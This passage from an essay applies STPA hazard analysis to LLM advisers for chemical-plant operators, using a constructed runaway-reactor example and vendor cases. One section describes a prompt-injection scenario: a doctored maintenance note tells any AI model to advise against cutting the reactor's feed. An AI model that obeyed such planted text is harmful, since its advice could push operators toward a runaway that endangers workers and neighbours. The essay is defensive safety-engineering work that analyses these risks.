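# Hazard analysis of LLM advisers for operators of safety-critical industrial plants

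## How AI advisers fit into plant control, and what hazard analysis asks

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it, ideally before any harm occurs. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have applied it for decades to pipes, valves, controllers and people. They now have a new kind of system to analyse, because vendors have begun to sell control rooms advisers built on large language models (LLMs). An adviser recommends actions to a plant operator but cannot carry them out itself. An LLM is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

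System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one candidate method. It looks for unsafe control as well as failed components, so it seems suited to advisers, which can mislead an operator even when every part of them runs normally. However, nobody appears to have published a full STPA of an LLM adviser in a working plant, so it is unclear how well the method would work there. It is also unclear whether STPA can distinguish a model fault (an unintended error by the adviser) from manipulation (a deliberate change to the adviser or its inputs, made to alter its advice).

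### The layers of plant control

The basic unit of plant control is the control loop, described in the 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses that value and a target, the set point, to calculate a command, and sends it to an actuator such as a valve or a motor, which changes the process. Then the sensor measures again. Loops can nest, with one loop supplying the set point of another, and each cycle takes anything from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch the values and change the set points through a human-machine interface, in practice a console of screens.

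Take a constructed example, a cooled chemical reactor whose details and numbers are all invented:

- Two liquids react in a tank and give off heat, which water in a surrounding jacket carries away. The reaction speeds up steeply as it gets hotter, while the cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between tank and jacket. Above some temperature the heat outruns the cooling and the reactor heats itself, a runaway reaction.
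- A regulatory loop holds the tank at 80 °C by opening and closing the cooling-water valve.
- An alarm sounds at 90 °C. The operator can then cut the feed of reactants, look for the cause, or shut the reactor down.
- At 105 °C a safety instrumented system closes the feed valve. This is separate automatic protection, with its own sensor and logic, that brings the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit.

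Large plants add more automation above the control loops. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) lists model predictive control, which coordinates many loops at once, and real-time optimisation, which adjusts them to increase profit. All of this automation depends on the process staying inside its design envelope. Once the process leaves it, the automation can only raise alarms or trip the plant.

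The operator handles everything between the alarm and the trip, which on the constructed reactor is the range from 90 to 105 °C. The operator has to notice the departure from normal operation, diagnose it from incomplete and sometimes contradictory measurements, and decide on a correction. Letting the plant trip every time would be a poor policy, because each trip loses production and puts the plant through shutdown and start-up transients, where, as Alhazmi notes, process-safety incidents concentrate.

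The operator often does this work while many alarms are active. One upset can set off many alarms in quick succession, which is called an alarm flood. *From Detection to Action* (2026) cites earlier research that such floods can overwhelm operators. An adviser is meant to help during these floods.

### From an alarm to a recommendation

Suppose that a strainer in the example reactor's cooling-water line slowly clogs. The water flow falls and the control loop opens its valve all the way, but the temperature still reaches 90 °C and the alarm sounds. The operator asks the adviser what to do.

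Software around the model first collects the current readings, recent trends and active alarms and turns them into text. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes such a setup on a laboratory rig with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returned stepwise guidance, such as moving a control in 5% increments and holding for 30 seconds after each, and it flagged impossible readings such as negative flows. The model's advice depends heavily on what the text includes. On a simulated plant, Alhazmi's software gave a model the margin to every hard limit and the projected time to reach it, but showed operating targets only as set points next to measurements. Once the summary also stated the deviation from target, the model followed a commanded change of product grade in all three scenarios that called for one.

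Next comes retrieval, the search for passages in the plant's own documents that bear on the question. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested it on the manuals of Fincantieri, a maker of complex naval systems, which has over 100 manuals with hundreds of procedures in each. The software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings lie close together. It converts the question in the same way, and ranks the chunks by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the chunk's vector *c*:

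cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The formula does not test whether a procedure applies to the plant's present condition. Troubleshooting procedures resemble one another, and Rossi and colleagues found that the correct text often was not ranked first or was not retrieved at all. The language model could make up for some of this, but they still concluded that the answer must always come with its sources so that the operator can check it. *From Detection to Action* notes that document search also works less well when a recovery depends on relations among equipment, interlocks and operating modes that are scattered across many documents.

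The software then assembles the prompt, the whole text that the model receives: the vendor's standing instructions, the description of the plant's state, the retrieved passages and the operator's question. The model generates an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what precedes it. Two well-known weaknesses of LLMs can affect the answer. A hallucination is a fluent statement that neither the inputs nor the facts support, such as a recommendation to open a bypass valve that the reactor does not have. Prompt injection is manipulation by text that the model treats as an instruction although its source has no authority to give one. It is possible because instructions and documents reach the model as one stream of text. On the constructed plant, someone with access to the maintenance notes could add a line telling any AI assistant to advise against cutting the feed to this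 reactor.

Finally, the console displays the advice and the operator decides what to do. Suppose the adviser recommends keeping the feed steady and waiting for the cooling to catch up, because it has retrieved the start-up procedure, in which a 90 °C alarm is expected and waiting is correct. With a clogged strainer, however, waiting takes the reactor towards a runaway. The doctored maintenance note could have led the adviser to give the same advice.

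### What vendors have sold so far

The best-documented commercial case is Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, which runs on its Experion PKS control system. Honeywell (2026) announced the commercial launch in March, after pilots at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, and claimed that the product predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead during the pilots. Other reported lead times differ. The previous November, Honeywell (2025) reported an average of 12 minutes for five events at the delayed coking unit of TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at that refinery, later gave a range of 10 to 18 minutes for dips in steam pressure, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026).

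These figures may describe different events and periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. But neither of Honeywell's releases reports the number of false alerts or missed events, and without those numbers it is hard to judge how useful a lead time is. Klein's account is more useful because it includes an unsuccessful application as well as a successful one. Operators had acted on at least two of the steam alerts, and Klein counted this as validation. Another model predicted drum levels with 75% accuracy, but TotalEnergies stopped using it for this purpose because the decision to switch drums also depended on conditions outside the model.

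The engineers' account differs from Honeywell's launch announcement, which credits language models with analysing site data in real time. The steam model improved when its developers added inputs such as rate of change, volatility and distance to the threshold, which are the inputs of a numerical forecasting model. The alarm guidance at Port Arthur covers more than 300 coker tags (named points in the control system). AI models prepared it offline from past alarms, past responses and plant drawings, and TotalEnergies' experts validated and approved it. Honeywell's *Experion Operations Assistant* brochure likewise says that operators see only assistance that an expert or senior operator has approved.

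In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Colin Hams, an offering manager at Honeywell, gives the clearest account of how the successor platform, Experion Cognition, limits its language model's role. A small language model translates written procedures into work instructions, machine learning searches process data for anomalies, and fixed rules handle known conditions. "We're not generating this on the fly at runtime," he said, and gave hallucination as the reason.

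Chevron adopted a similar arrangement after trying machine learning alone, which its engineer Amit Jain said had produced "a lot of hallucinations" (Control Global, *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge*, 2025). He seems to have used the word more loosely than it is used above, to mean false links between an alarm and an operator's action that was really a response to something elsewhere in the plant. Chevron added a knowledge graph, a map of how equipment, controls and safety procedures connect, and a person approves each recommendation before operators see it.

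Other products do seem to show operators a language model's answers live. Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024) reported that the Honeywell assistant also had a conversational agent for questions in ordinary language. The leaflet for Emerson's *Ovation AI Alarm Insight Agent* advertises LLMs that run on hardware at the plant, explain alarms, and condense alarm floods into summaries with root causes. A companion product, Emerson's *Ovation AI Sequence Assistant Agent*, recommends checks and next actions when a start-up sequence stalls, and takes follow-up questions. All these descriptions come from the vendors and include no performance figures.

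The difference between approved and live advice matters to a hazard analyst because nobody reads live advice before the operator does. A recommendation from an approved library can still be wrong because the expert made a mistake, the plant has since changed, or the software shows it in the wrong situation. Live advice can also go wrong in all those ways.

Some products are starting to do more than advise. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition as a platform that makes automated decisions as well as recommendations, with a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi and sales planned for the third quarter. A system that acts by itself is not an adviser in the sense used here, and its errors can affect the plant without an operator first judging its output.

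Alhazmi's simulations give some idea of what the language model itself could contribute, although there too the model acted rather than advised. They used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark derived from a real chemical process. The model could choose only from a short list of actions, and a separate program checked each choice against limits, with a forward simulation for the more consequential ones. Over 39 episodes, the plant tripped 15 times under its ordinary regulatory loops. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, set to high reasoning effort, kept it within all hard constraints every time, as did a simple scripted rule table with the same information and checks. But the model was better at diagnosis and named the true cause at some point in all 15 dangerous episodes, compared with two for the rule table. An operator would most want diagnosis from an adviser, but a program that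 checks limits cannot verify it.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of MIT originated. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes safety as a control problem. Controllers, whether people or software, have to keep the system within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure, and losses occur when the parts interact in a way that violates those constraints. A loss is an outcome that the plant's stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury or a toxic release. Leveson contrasts this model with the older view that an accident is a chain of failures, each causing the next. STAMP still counts component failures as causes, but a loss can also occur when every component works as its designers intended.

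Her main case is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after its catalyst had been replaced, and warmed it with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which nobody expected, and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. Heating continued, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The physical protections worked as designed until the vessels gave way.

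Leveson examines why the operators kept adding heat, where most accident reports would stop at human error. She looks at their process model, which is what a controller, human or machine, believes about the state of the plant. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. The displays did not show them how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Everybody, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

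An adviser in that control room would have retrieved information from the plant's documents, including work instructions that inexperienced operators had written and no safety expert had reviewed. Even if it had reported them perfectly, it would probably have repeated the mistaken belief and cited the instructions as its source.

Alhazmi's simulations include a small software version of the same thing. In one episode Sonnet 5, this time at low reasoning effort, mistook an upset in the feed composition for a sticking valve and repeatedly corrected the set points. The checking program accepted every action as admissible, and the plant tripped. Alhazmi draws no rate from this single case, but it shows that a gate, a check outside the language model that can block or flag a recommendation before anyone acts on it, can work as intended at every step and still not prevent a trip.

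### What FMEA and HAZOP would make of the same error

STPA is mostly compared with two older methods. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components one at a time and work out how each could fail and with what effect. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section and considers deviations from the intended conditions, such as no flow or too high a temperature. Applied to the constructed adviser that retrieves the start-up procedure while the strainer clogs, an FMEA would catch a dead server or a broken link to the document store. It might also have a line for "wrong output", but nothing would lead the analyst from there to the start-up procedure, since the sensors, the search and the model all worked as built. A HAZOP would find the clogged strainer under "less cooling flow". It would then probably list the 90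 °C alarm and the operator's response as the safeguard, but the adviser has undermined that response. In STPA, analysts identify the situations in which "keep the feed steady" is dangerous advice, then work out how the adviser could come to give it in one of them. That leads fairly directly to the reactor's operating mode, which the search never took into account.

A thoughtful HAZOP team could raise the same point. The size of STPA's advantage in practice is less settled than its advocates sometimes suggest. Leveson and Thomas write in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found, and many more. In a later article, Leveson writes more cautiously that few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. She considers the best of them to be a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues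 of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions before the system went into operation but missed a requirement to cut off a seal-gas valve during a trip, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size identified the requirement in less than half the time, without knowing about the fire.

That result is impressive, but the plant had already had an accident that its HAZOP missed, so the comparison could hardly have favoured HAZOP on the most important point. The comparison supports using STPA where software and people share control, as they do when operators use an AI adviser. It does not estimate how often STPA would find something that HAZOP misses, or the reverse.

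STPA has four steps. First, analysts define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to those losses under worst-case conditions. Second, they model the control structure as a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Third, they identify unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a particular context. Fourth, they look for causal scenarios, which are accounts of how an unsafe control action could come about or how a safe one could fail to take effect.

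According to Leveson and Thomas, the second and third steps are the same for safety and security. Leveson goes further and says that STPA identifies the scenarios that can lead to a loss, so that designers and operators can eliminate them, without distinguishing intentional from unintentional causes. This helps the designer of the constructed reactor's adviser, because one fix may deal with both the misplaced start-up procedure and the doctored maintenance note. But an engineer who later finds the bad recommendation in the log needs to know which of the two produced it.

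## Defining the losses and drawing the control structure

An STPA of the reactor's adviser begins with the reactor. Before the analysts look at any software, they and the plant's stakeholders have to agree on which outcomes are unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. People who work at the constructed reactor or live near it value their lives and health. The regulator wants clean air and water, and the owner wants the equipment intact and the product sold. That gives four losses:

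- L-1: People die or suffer injury.
- L-2: Toxic material pollutes the surroundings.
- L-3: The reactor or other equipment suffers damage.
- L-4: The plant loses production.

The list includes lost production (L-4) because an adviser that recommended stopping the feed at every alarm would rarely contribute to an explosion, and without L-4 nothing in the analysis would count against it. The stakeholders can still rank L-4 far below L-1.

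AI systems may call for a longer list of losses. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), based on three case studies. These covered a Dutch hospital's algorithm for estimating preterm infants' risk of late-onset sepsis (a dangerous infection), a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, and storyboard artists' use of image generators. Besides safety and performance losses, the researchers found what they call sociotechnical losses, such as loss of the infants' privacy and the artists' creativity.

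Loss of operator skill is an obvious candidate for the reactor's list of losses, because people who follow an adviser for years may get worse at diagnosing upsets alone. Its place on the list is debatable. Operators may value their skill for its own sake, but the owner would mostly worry that its decline could lead to L-1, which makes the decline a cause of a loss rather than a loss itself. The constructed analysis leaves it out, and Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record such exclusions.

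### Why a hallucination is not a hazard

We need numbers to define the hazards exactly. The hypothetical reactor still runs at 80 °C with an alarm at 90 °C, but its automatic trip is now at 110 °C instead of 105 °C. We assume that when the cooling fails completely, the temperature rises at a steady 2 °C a minute, although a real runaway accelerates. The operator therefore has (110 − 90) / 2 = 10 minutes between the alarm and the trip. The adviser reads alarms, sensor history, procedures and maintenance notes. It can recommend opening a reserve cooling line, stopping the feed, continuing as before, or disregarding a sensor.

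In STPA the description of a hazard names the whole system, a condition that the system must not get into, and the losses that could follow:

- H-1: The reactor's temperature exceeds 110 °C [L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4].
- H-2: The reactor releases its contents outside the vessel [L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4].
- H-3: The reactor stops production, outside a planned shutdown, with its temperature and cooling normal [L-4].

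A hazard does not have to cause a loss every time. Above 110 °C the trip closes the feed valve, which may be enough to prevent a loss on most days. But the liquids already in the tank keep reacting, and if the cooling is still out, the vessel could burst. A toxic release may also harm nobody if the wind is favourable. The plant's designers cannot control the wind, so Leveson and Thomas have analysts assume the worst case and concentrate on the release.

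"The model hallucinates" does not fit this pattern because it describes one component, not the condition of the reactor. Leveson and Thomas class "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as possible causes of hazards, and hallucination belongs with them. Analysts who listed it as a hazard would look for ways the model could invent things. They could then miss cases like the clogged strainer, where the model passed on a genuine start-up procedure that did not apply. Many hallucinations, such as a wrong publication date for a manual, would also do the reactor no harm. Hallucination comes back in the fourth step as one possible cause of bad advice, along with retrieval errors, broken sensors and doctored notes.

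For the same reason, H-1 is the same hazard whether a model fault or manipulation brings it about.

The answer changes somewhat if the software is the whole system under analysis. Schulker (2024) analyzes such a case in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, a proposal from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. His example is a system that answers questions about military planning orders, each of which can exceed 100 pages. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer. This is a reasonable hazard for the developers, who control little beyond the software. Hallucination is still a cause of the hazard, because "LLM provides non-factual response" is one of 17 unsafe control actions on Schulker's list, and some of the others, such as retrieving irrelevant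 records, can produce the same wrong answer.

A vendor could analyse the reactor's adviser in this way, but with the reactor outside the boundary, it could not distinguish a wrong answer that wastes a minute from one that leads to a runaway. A right answer could also be dangerous if it came after the ten minutes. The plant would therefore need its own analysis, in which the vendor's hazard becomes one of the causes.

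Rismani and colleagues handled this by drawing several boundaries. For the sepsis algorithm, they analysed data collection, model development and clinical use separately. A mislabelled training set is a hazard for data collection, because the purpose of that system is to produce a good training set, but it is a cause of hazards for clinical use. They set the boundaries where people could make decisions, partly because developers said they had limited insight into what a model had learned and limited control over it.

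But one of their clinical hazards, a physician misunderstanding the algorithm's output, seems to break the rule. The physician is part of the system, so this is a cause, much like the distracted operator. The other two clinical hazards, a misdiagnosis that leads to antibiotics and a late diagnosis, are closer to conditions of the care as a whole. An analyst who adapted the first hazard for the reactor would write "the operator misunderstands the advice", which would leave out every case in which the operator understands bad advice and follows it.

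System-level constraints are conditions the system must satisfy to prevent the hazards, and analysts get them by inverting the hazards. Inverting H-1 gives SC-1, which requires that the reactor's temperature not exceed 110 °C. A constraint can also cover the case where prevention has failed. SC-2 requires the plant to detect a reactor temperature above 110 °C and prevent a release.

Neither constraint mentions the adviser or prescribes a solution. A constraint such as "A second model must check the first" would commit the plant to one design before anyone had worked out what could go wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to frontier AI systems, derives its constraints by the same inversion. One of them requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. It rightly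 leaves the means open, but checking it would require measuring those capabilities, whereas SC-1 can be checked with a working thermometer.

### The control structure before the adviser arrives

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. They ask what must be controlled to prevent each hazard. For H-1, it is the heat the reaction produces and the heat the cooling removes.

In the diagram, a higher position means more authority. The reactor goes at the bottom, with the regulatory loop and the safety instrumented system side by side above it. The operator is above the regulatory loop and can change its set point or bypass it by opening the reserve cooling or stopping the feed directly. A shift supervisor is above the operator. Horizontal arrows stand for information that is neither a command nor feedback.

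An arrow in the diagram shows only that somebody can send a command. The recipient may not obey it, and Leveson and Thomas point out that disobeying is sometimes the safe choice. The diagram also omits purely physical relations, such as fire spreading from one vessel to the next, so a plant would need other methods to analyse those.

Next, each controller receives responsibilities. From these the analysts work out what the controller has to know, and from that which feedback it needs. For the operator of the constructed reactor, the result looks like this:

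| The operator has to | and must therefore know | which could come from |
|---|---|---|
| open the reserve cooling when the main cooling fails | whether cooling water is flowing | a flow meter on the jacket |
| stop the feed if the cooling will not recover in time | how many minutes remain before 110 °C | the temperature and its trend |
| continue if the alarm is a normal part of start-up | whether the reactor is starting up | the operating mode in the control system |
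| disregard a sensor only if it is faulty | whether other instruments agree with it | a second sensor, an up-to-date maintenance record |

An adviser that recommends these actions needs the same information. The constructed adviser has the flow and the temperature in its sensor history, but none of its four inputs includes the operating mode. It can only infer the mode from the trends or, worse, from whichever procedure the search returned. This gap led to the misplaced start-up procedure. A careful team could find the gap at this point, before considering any unsafe actions.

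### Three places for the adviser

The hardest choice in the second step is where to put the adviser in the diagram. It could be a source of feedback, a controller whose control action is advice, or part of the operator.

In the **feedback** version, the adviser sits below the operator. An arrow labelled "question" goes down to it, and one labelled "recommendation" comes back up next to the arrows for temperature and alarms. There is a good case for this version because the operator has authority over the plant and the adviser has none. A recommendation that prompts the operator to act is still feedback, because Leveson and Thomas distinguish influence from control. A high-temperature signal, for example, is feedback even though it may cause a controller to turn on a fan. Similarly, a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but does not command it.

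The drawing also shows that asking the adviser is an action, which the operator can fail to take or take too late.

Unlike a thermometer, however, the adviser selects among procedures, and its selection depends on prompt text that may misrepresent the reactor. If the diagram shows the adviser as one more instrument, there is no obvious place to record what it would have to get right. Analysts also would not ask in the third step what happens if a recommendation never comes, because that step covers only control actions.

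When the adviser is drawn as a **controller**, it sits above the operator and sends down four kinds of control action: open the reserve cooling, stop the feed, continue, and disregard the sensor. It has its own process model and receives feedback from the plant. For each recommendation, the analysts can then ask when giving it, withholding it or giving it late would be dangerous. They use the answers to build the table of unsafe advice in the third step.

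Rismani and colleagues drew their sepsis warning system in both of these ways. If physicians may ignore the alarm, the diagram places them above the system and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to use the system, the diagram places the system above them and the alarm becomes a control action, in addition to the two in the first diagram. The twelve unsafe control actions they identified include alarms that are missing, false, late or too frequent. The hospital was still running the algorithm in shadow mode, where clinicians do not act on its output, so the analysis rests on simulated clinical use, and we can't tell from it which diagram would describe a working ward.

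Drawing the adviser as a controller overstates its authority, because it implies that the operator only passes advice on to the valves. How inaccurate this is depends on the plant. The drawing is fairly accurate if management requires operators to follow the adviser, or to write a justification whenever they don't. It may also be fairly accurate where the adviser is officially optional, because an operator alone on a night shift, with ten minutes to deal with forty alarms, may follow it every time. The analysts should therefore base the drawing on how operators use the adviser as well as on the written rules.

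The third version treats the adviser as part of the operator, with a single box called "operator with adviser" that takes in readings and sends out commands. Leveson and Thomas simplify similarly when they draw two or three pilots as one flight crew. Rismani and colleagues write that STPA treats every interaction as control or feedback and so captures joint decision-making and social influence poorly, which is also an argument for using a single box. When an operator has talked an upset through with a conversational adviser, it may be hard to say whose idea the decision was.

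But the combined box has no arrow between adviser and operator, so the diagram cannot show wrong, late or altered advice, or a disagreement between the two. It also has nowhere to put a gate. This is a serious drawback for studying manipulation, because the doctored maintenance note would enter the box unseen and a bad command would come out.

The recommendation to disregard a sensor is a good test of the three drawings because it does not act on the reactor. Suppose the strainer has clogged and the flow meter correctly shows a low flow. An old maintenance note describes the meter as faulty, so the adviser recommends disregarding it. An operator who agrees loses the one reading that shows the cooling has failed, and continuing then looks sensible. If the analysts draw the adviser as a controller, they see a control action that cuts one of the operator's feedback paths. If they draw it as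 feedback, they see two contradictory signals, and will find the problem if they ask how the operator resolves the contradiction. If they use the combined box, they see only a controller with a false belief.

Leveson and Thomas write that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If analysts label a control action as feedback, they miss it in the third step but find the same scenarios in the fourth, where they look at missing and delayed feedback. That seems right for the first two drawings, provided the team still has the time and patience to do the fourth step thoroughly. It doesn't apply to the combined box, because that drawing has no arrow to mislabel.

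The constructed example therefore uses the controller drawing, with a label on the operator's box to show that the operator has the final decision. It also keeps the arrows from the sensors to the operator separate from the adviser, so that the analysts can ask what the operator would know without the adviser.

### Inside the adviser's box

So far the adviser is a single box. This is enough to show that its advice can be dangerous, but to find out how the advice goes wrong the analysts need to see the parts. In the constructed adviser there are five:

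- The retriever, which searches the plant's documents, commands nothing, so its arrow is horizontal.
- The prompt contains what the adviser has on the reactor's present state. It is the part of the adviser's process model that an engineer can read. The rest is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and nobody can list what they imply about this reactor.
- The language model produces the recommendation.
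- The tools are read-only programs that the model can call. One fetches older sensor readings and another calculates the minutes left before the trip. A call is a control action and the result is feedback, so a call that the model never makes can matter as much as a wrong result.
- The gate, which can block a recommendation, is a controller too and needs its own information. A gate that knows the temperature but not the operating mode would let "continue" through at 90 °C, clogged strainer or not.

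The drawing also shows whether the adviser receives feedback on its own advice. If the operator opens the reserve cooling and the prompt doesn't record it, the adviser will base its next recommendation on the plant's state before the change.

Schulker divided his question-answering system into components in much the same way. Of his 17 unsafe control actions, three concern the embedding model, four the retrieval, four the LLM, five the surrounding software and its interface, and one the human, who fails to oversee the outputs. He then compared these actions with the kinds of measurement available to LLM developers. Some kinds had no bearing on the losses, and he found nothing in the LLM literature to help with cyber and information security. Security testing has advanced since January 2024, when he did this work, but the comparison is a good use of the method because it gives a plant reasons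 to ask for some test results and ignore others.

Most entries on Schulker's list omit the context in which the action is unsafe, which Leveson and Thomas require. The entry "Retrieval agent provides records that are not relevant" would not cover retrieving the reactor's start-up procedure, which is relevant to a 90 °C alarm by any ordinary measure. The procedure is dangerous only because the reactor was running normally and had lost its cooling. Analysts can record that context only if the reactor is in the diagram, and Schulker's boundary contains no equivalent of it.

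*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives a more recent example of dividing an LLM tool into separate controllers. It describes an STPA of a tool that helps engineers with hazard analysis. The controllers are the LLM, a layer of validators, a voting component, an export gate, and the on-call engineer. The hazards included an unlogged LLM call, two outputs that the records attributed to different model versions without any notice, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. A tool that writes reports has more time than one that advises on a hot reactor, so the details won't carry over directly. But the first two hazards concern records that an engineer at the reactor would also need. To tell a model fault from manipulation, the engineer would have to know which model version produced a bad recommendation and what its prompt contained.

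### The people who change the adviser

The diagram should also include several groups that can change the adviser without touching the reactor. The vendor supplies the model and its standing instructions and sends updates. Somebody at the plant approves or rejects each update. Maintainers repair the sensors and write the notes that the adviser reads.

The person who approves updates is also a controller with a process model. This person has to believe that the new version is at least as good for this reactor as the old one. In the constructed plant, the evidence for that belief is the vendor's report of a higher score on general engineering questions. Nobody has run the new version on the reactor's own past alarms, so the approver lacks the feedback needed to carry out this responsibility.

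Rismani and colleagues treat this kind of change as a class of causal scenario particular to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. They contrast it with traditional STPA on systems whose capabilities stay fixed. The contrast may be a little too strong, since ordinary plant software also gets updates, and the catalyst at Moerdijk had changed since its tests. But an update to a language model can alter its answers to questions that nobody thought to test, which makes the approver's job harder than it is for most software.

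The best example of such an analysis in an industrial plant is Idaho National Laboratory's *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023). It examines how information moves through a nuclear power plant, with the aim of automating more of it. It treats the flow of information as a control system and applies STPA to a generic preventive maintenance organisation, looking for ineffective control actions instead of unsafe ones. The analysis produced six system-level constraints and 27 design requirements, which the team expected to revise. Inspecting the finished control structure diagram was enough to reveal missing communication links between parts of the organisation at the same level of the hierarchy.

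They also studied a real incident at an industry partner's plant, the unintentional activation of an emergency diesel generator. They used CAST, a method related to STPA that works backwards from an event. A person set the generator off, but the analysis identified perceived time and schedule pressure as an important underlying contributor. The pressure exposed weak coordination within and between departments and strained the plant's established processes, until somebody made the final mistake. A diagram with only an operator, a console and a generator would have left out these factors.

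Neither analysis involved an LLM adviser, and the STPA used a generic organisation, so the findings don't estimate how often such gaps occur in real plants. But they do suggest looking for missing links between groups at the same level in the constructed plant. The old note about the flow meter is an example. A technician repaired the meter last week and told the operators at the shift handover, but nobody told the person who looks after the adviser's document store. Everyone did their job as defined, yet the note is still there and the adviser still treats the meter as faulty. On the diagram, the missing link is a horizontal arrow between the maintainers and the person who looks after the document store.

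The complete diagram has about a dozen boxes, which is too many for a first attempt. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting with three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions. For the reactor, the team would first draw the operator, the adviser, the safety instrumented system and the reactor, then add the vendor, the approver and the maintainers after agreeing on the small version.

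## Identifying unsafe advice and unsafe operator actions

In the third step, the analysts work out when each control action on the diagram would be dangerous. For the constructed reactor, they begin with the adviser's four recommendations: open the reserve cooling, stop the feed, continue, and disregard the flow meter. Each is good advice in some situation, so the analysts have to find the situations in which it leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas note that commands in general are safe in some situations, since engineers would not build in a command that was always unsafe.

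They write each finding as a sentence with five parts. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives an example from a car, in which the computer provides the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving. The parts are the controller (the computer), the type (it provides the command), the control action (shift to park), the context (the vehicle is moving) and a link to the hazard that could follow. An entry for the adviser looks like this:

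> The adviser gives the recommendation "continue" while the main cooling has failed and the temperature is rising [H-1].

H-1 is the hazard that the reactor exceeds 110 °C.

Leveson and Thomas warn against two mistakes in writing the context. One is to replace the context with the outcome, as in "the adviser recommends continuing, which causes an explosion". A designer can't tell from this when the recommendation must not appear. The other is to describe a controller's belief instead of the true state of the plant. "The adviser recommends continuing when it wrongly infers a start-up" describes a cause of the bad advice, and causes belong to the fourth step. The entry, like the hazards, is therefore worded the same whether the cause is a model fault or manipulation.

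Unsafe advice is a recommendation, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context if the operator relies on the adviser. The adviser's entries include the operator's reliance as an extra condition because the adviser cannot move a valve itself.

### Four types of unsafe advice

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the adviser they look like this:

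- **Not given.** The adviser does not recommend opening the reserve cooling while the main cooling has failed and the temperature is rising.
- **Given.** The adviser recommends continuing in that same context.
- **Given too early, too late or out of order.** The adviser recommends the reserve cooling, but only seven minutes after the alarm.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long.** "Continue" was correct when it appeared, but it is still on the screen after the strainer has clogged.

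The last type of unsafe control action applies only to actions that have a duration. A recommendation can have one even though it looks like a single message, because it stays on the console and the operator may keep relying on it after the plant has changed. "Disregard the flow meter," for example, holds until somebody withdraws it, which can take days. Analysts can treat such advice as continuous, or they can add a "withdraw the recommendation" action and ask when it would come too late. Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's brake command to show that both approaches cover the same problems.

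They also write that the four types provably cover every way a listed action can go wrong. The list of actions itself may still be incomplete, which is the harder problem with an adviser that writes free text.

Leveson and Thomas advise against dropping an entry just because something else would probably catch the error. Their example aircraft has a second braking system that pilots can operate by hand, but they still list the automatic brakes' failure to act on landing, because in the worst case the second system may not work either. For the reactor, the gate, the automatic trip and the operator's judgement are all such safeguards, so none of them justifies deleting an entry.

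This seems right for advice the adviser gives. It's less obvious for advice it fails to give, because operators dealt with alarms for decades without an adviser, and missing advice is dangerous only if the operator is waiting for it. The constructed analysis is based on the worst case, in which the operator does wait. If a plant's operators use the adviser only for an occasional second opinion, these entries could reasonably go lower on that plant's list.

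### Thomas's context tables

Analysts who simply brainstorm unsafe control actions can miss contexts. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, replaced the brainstorming with a procedure. He wrote a hazardous control action as four elements:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

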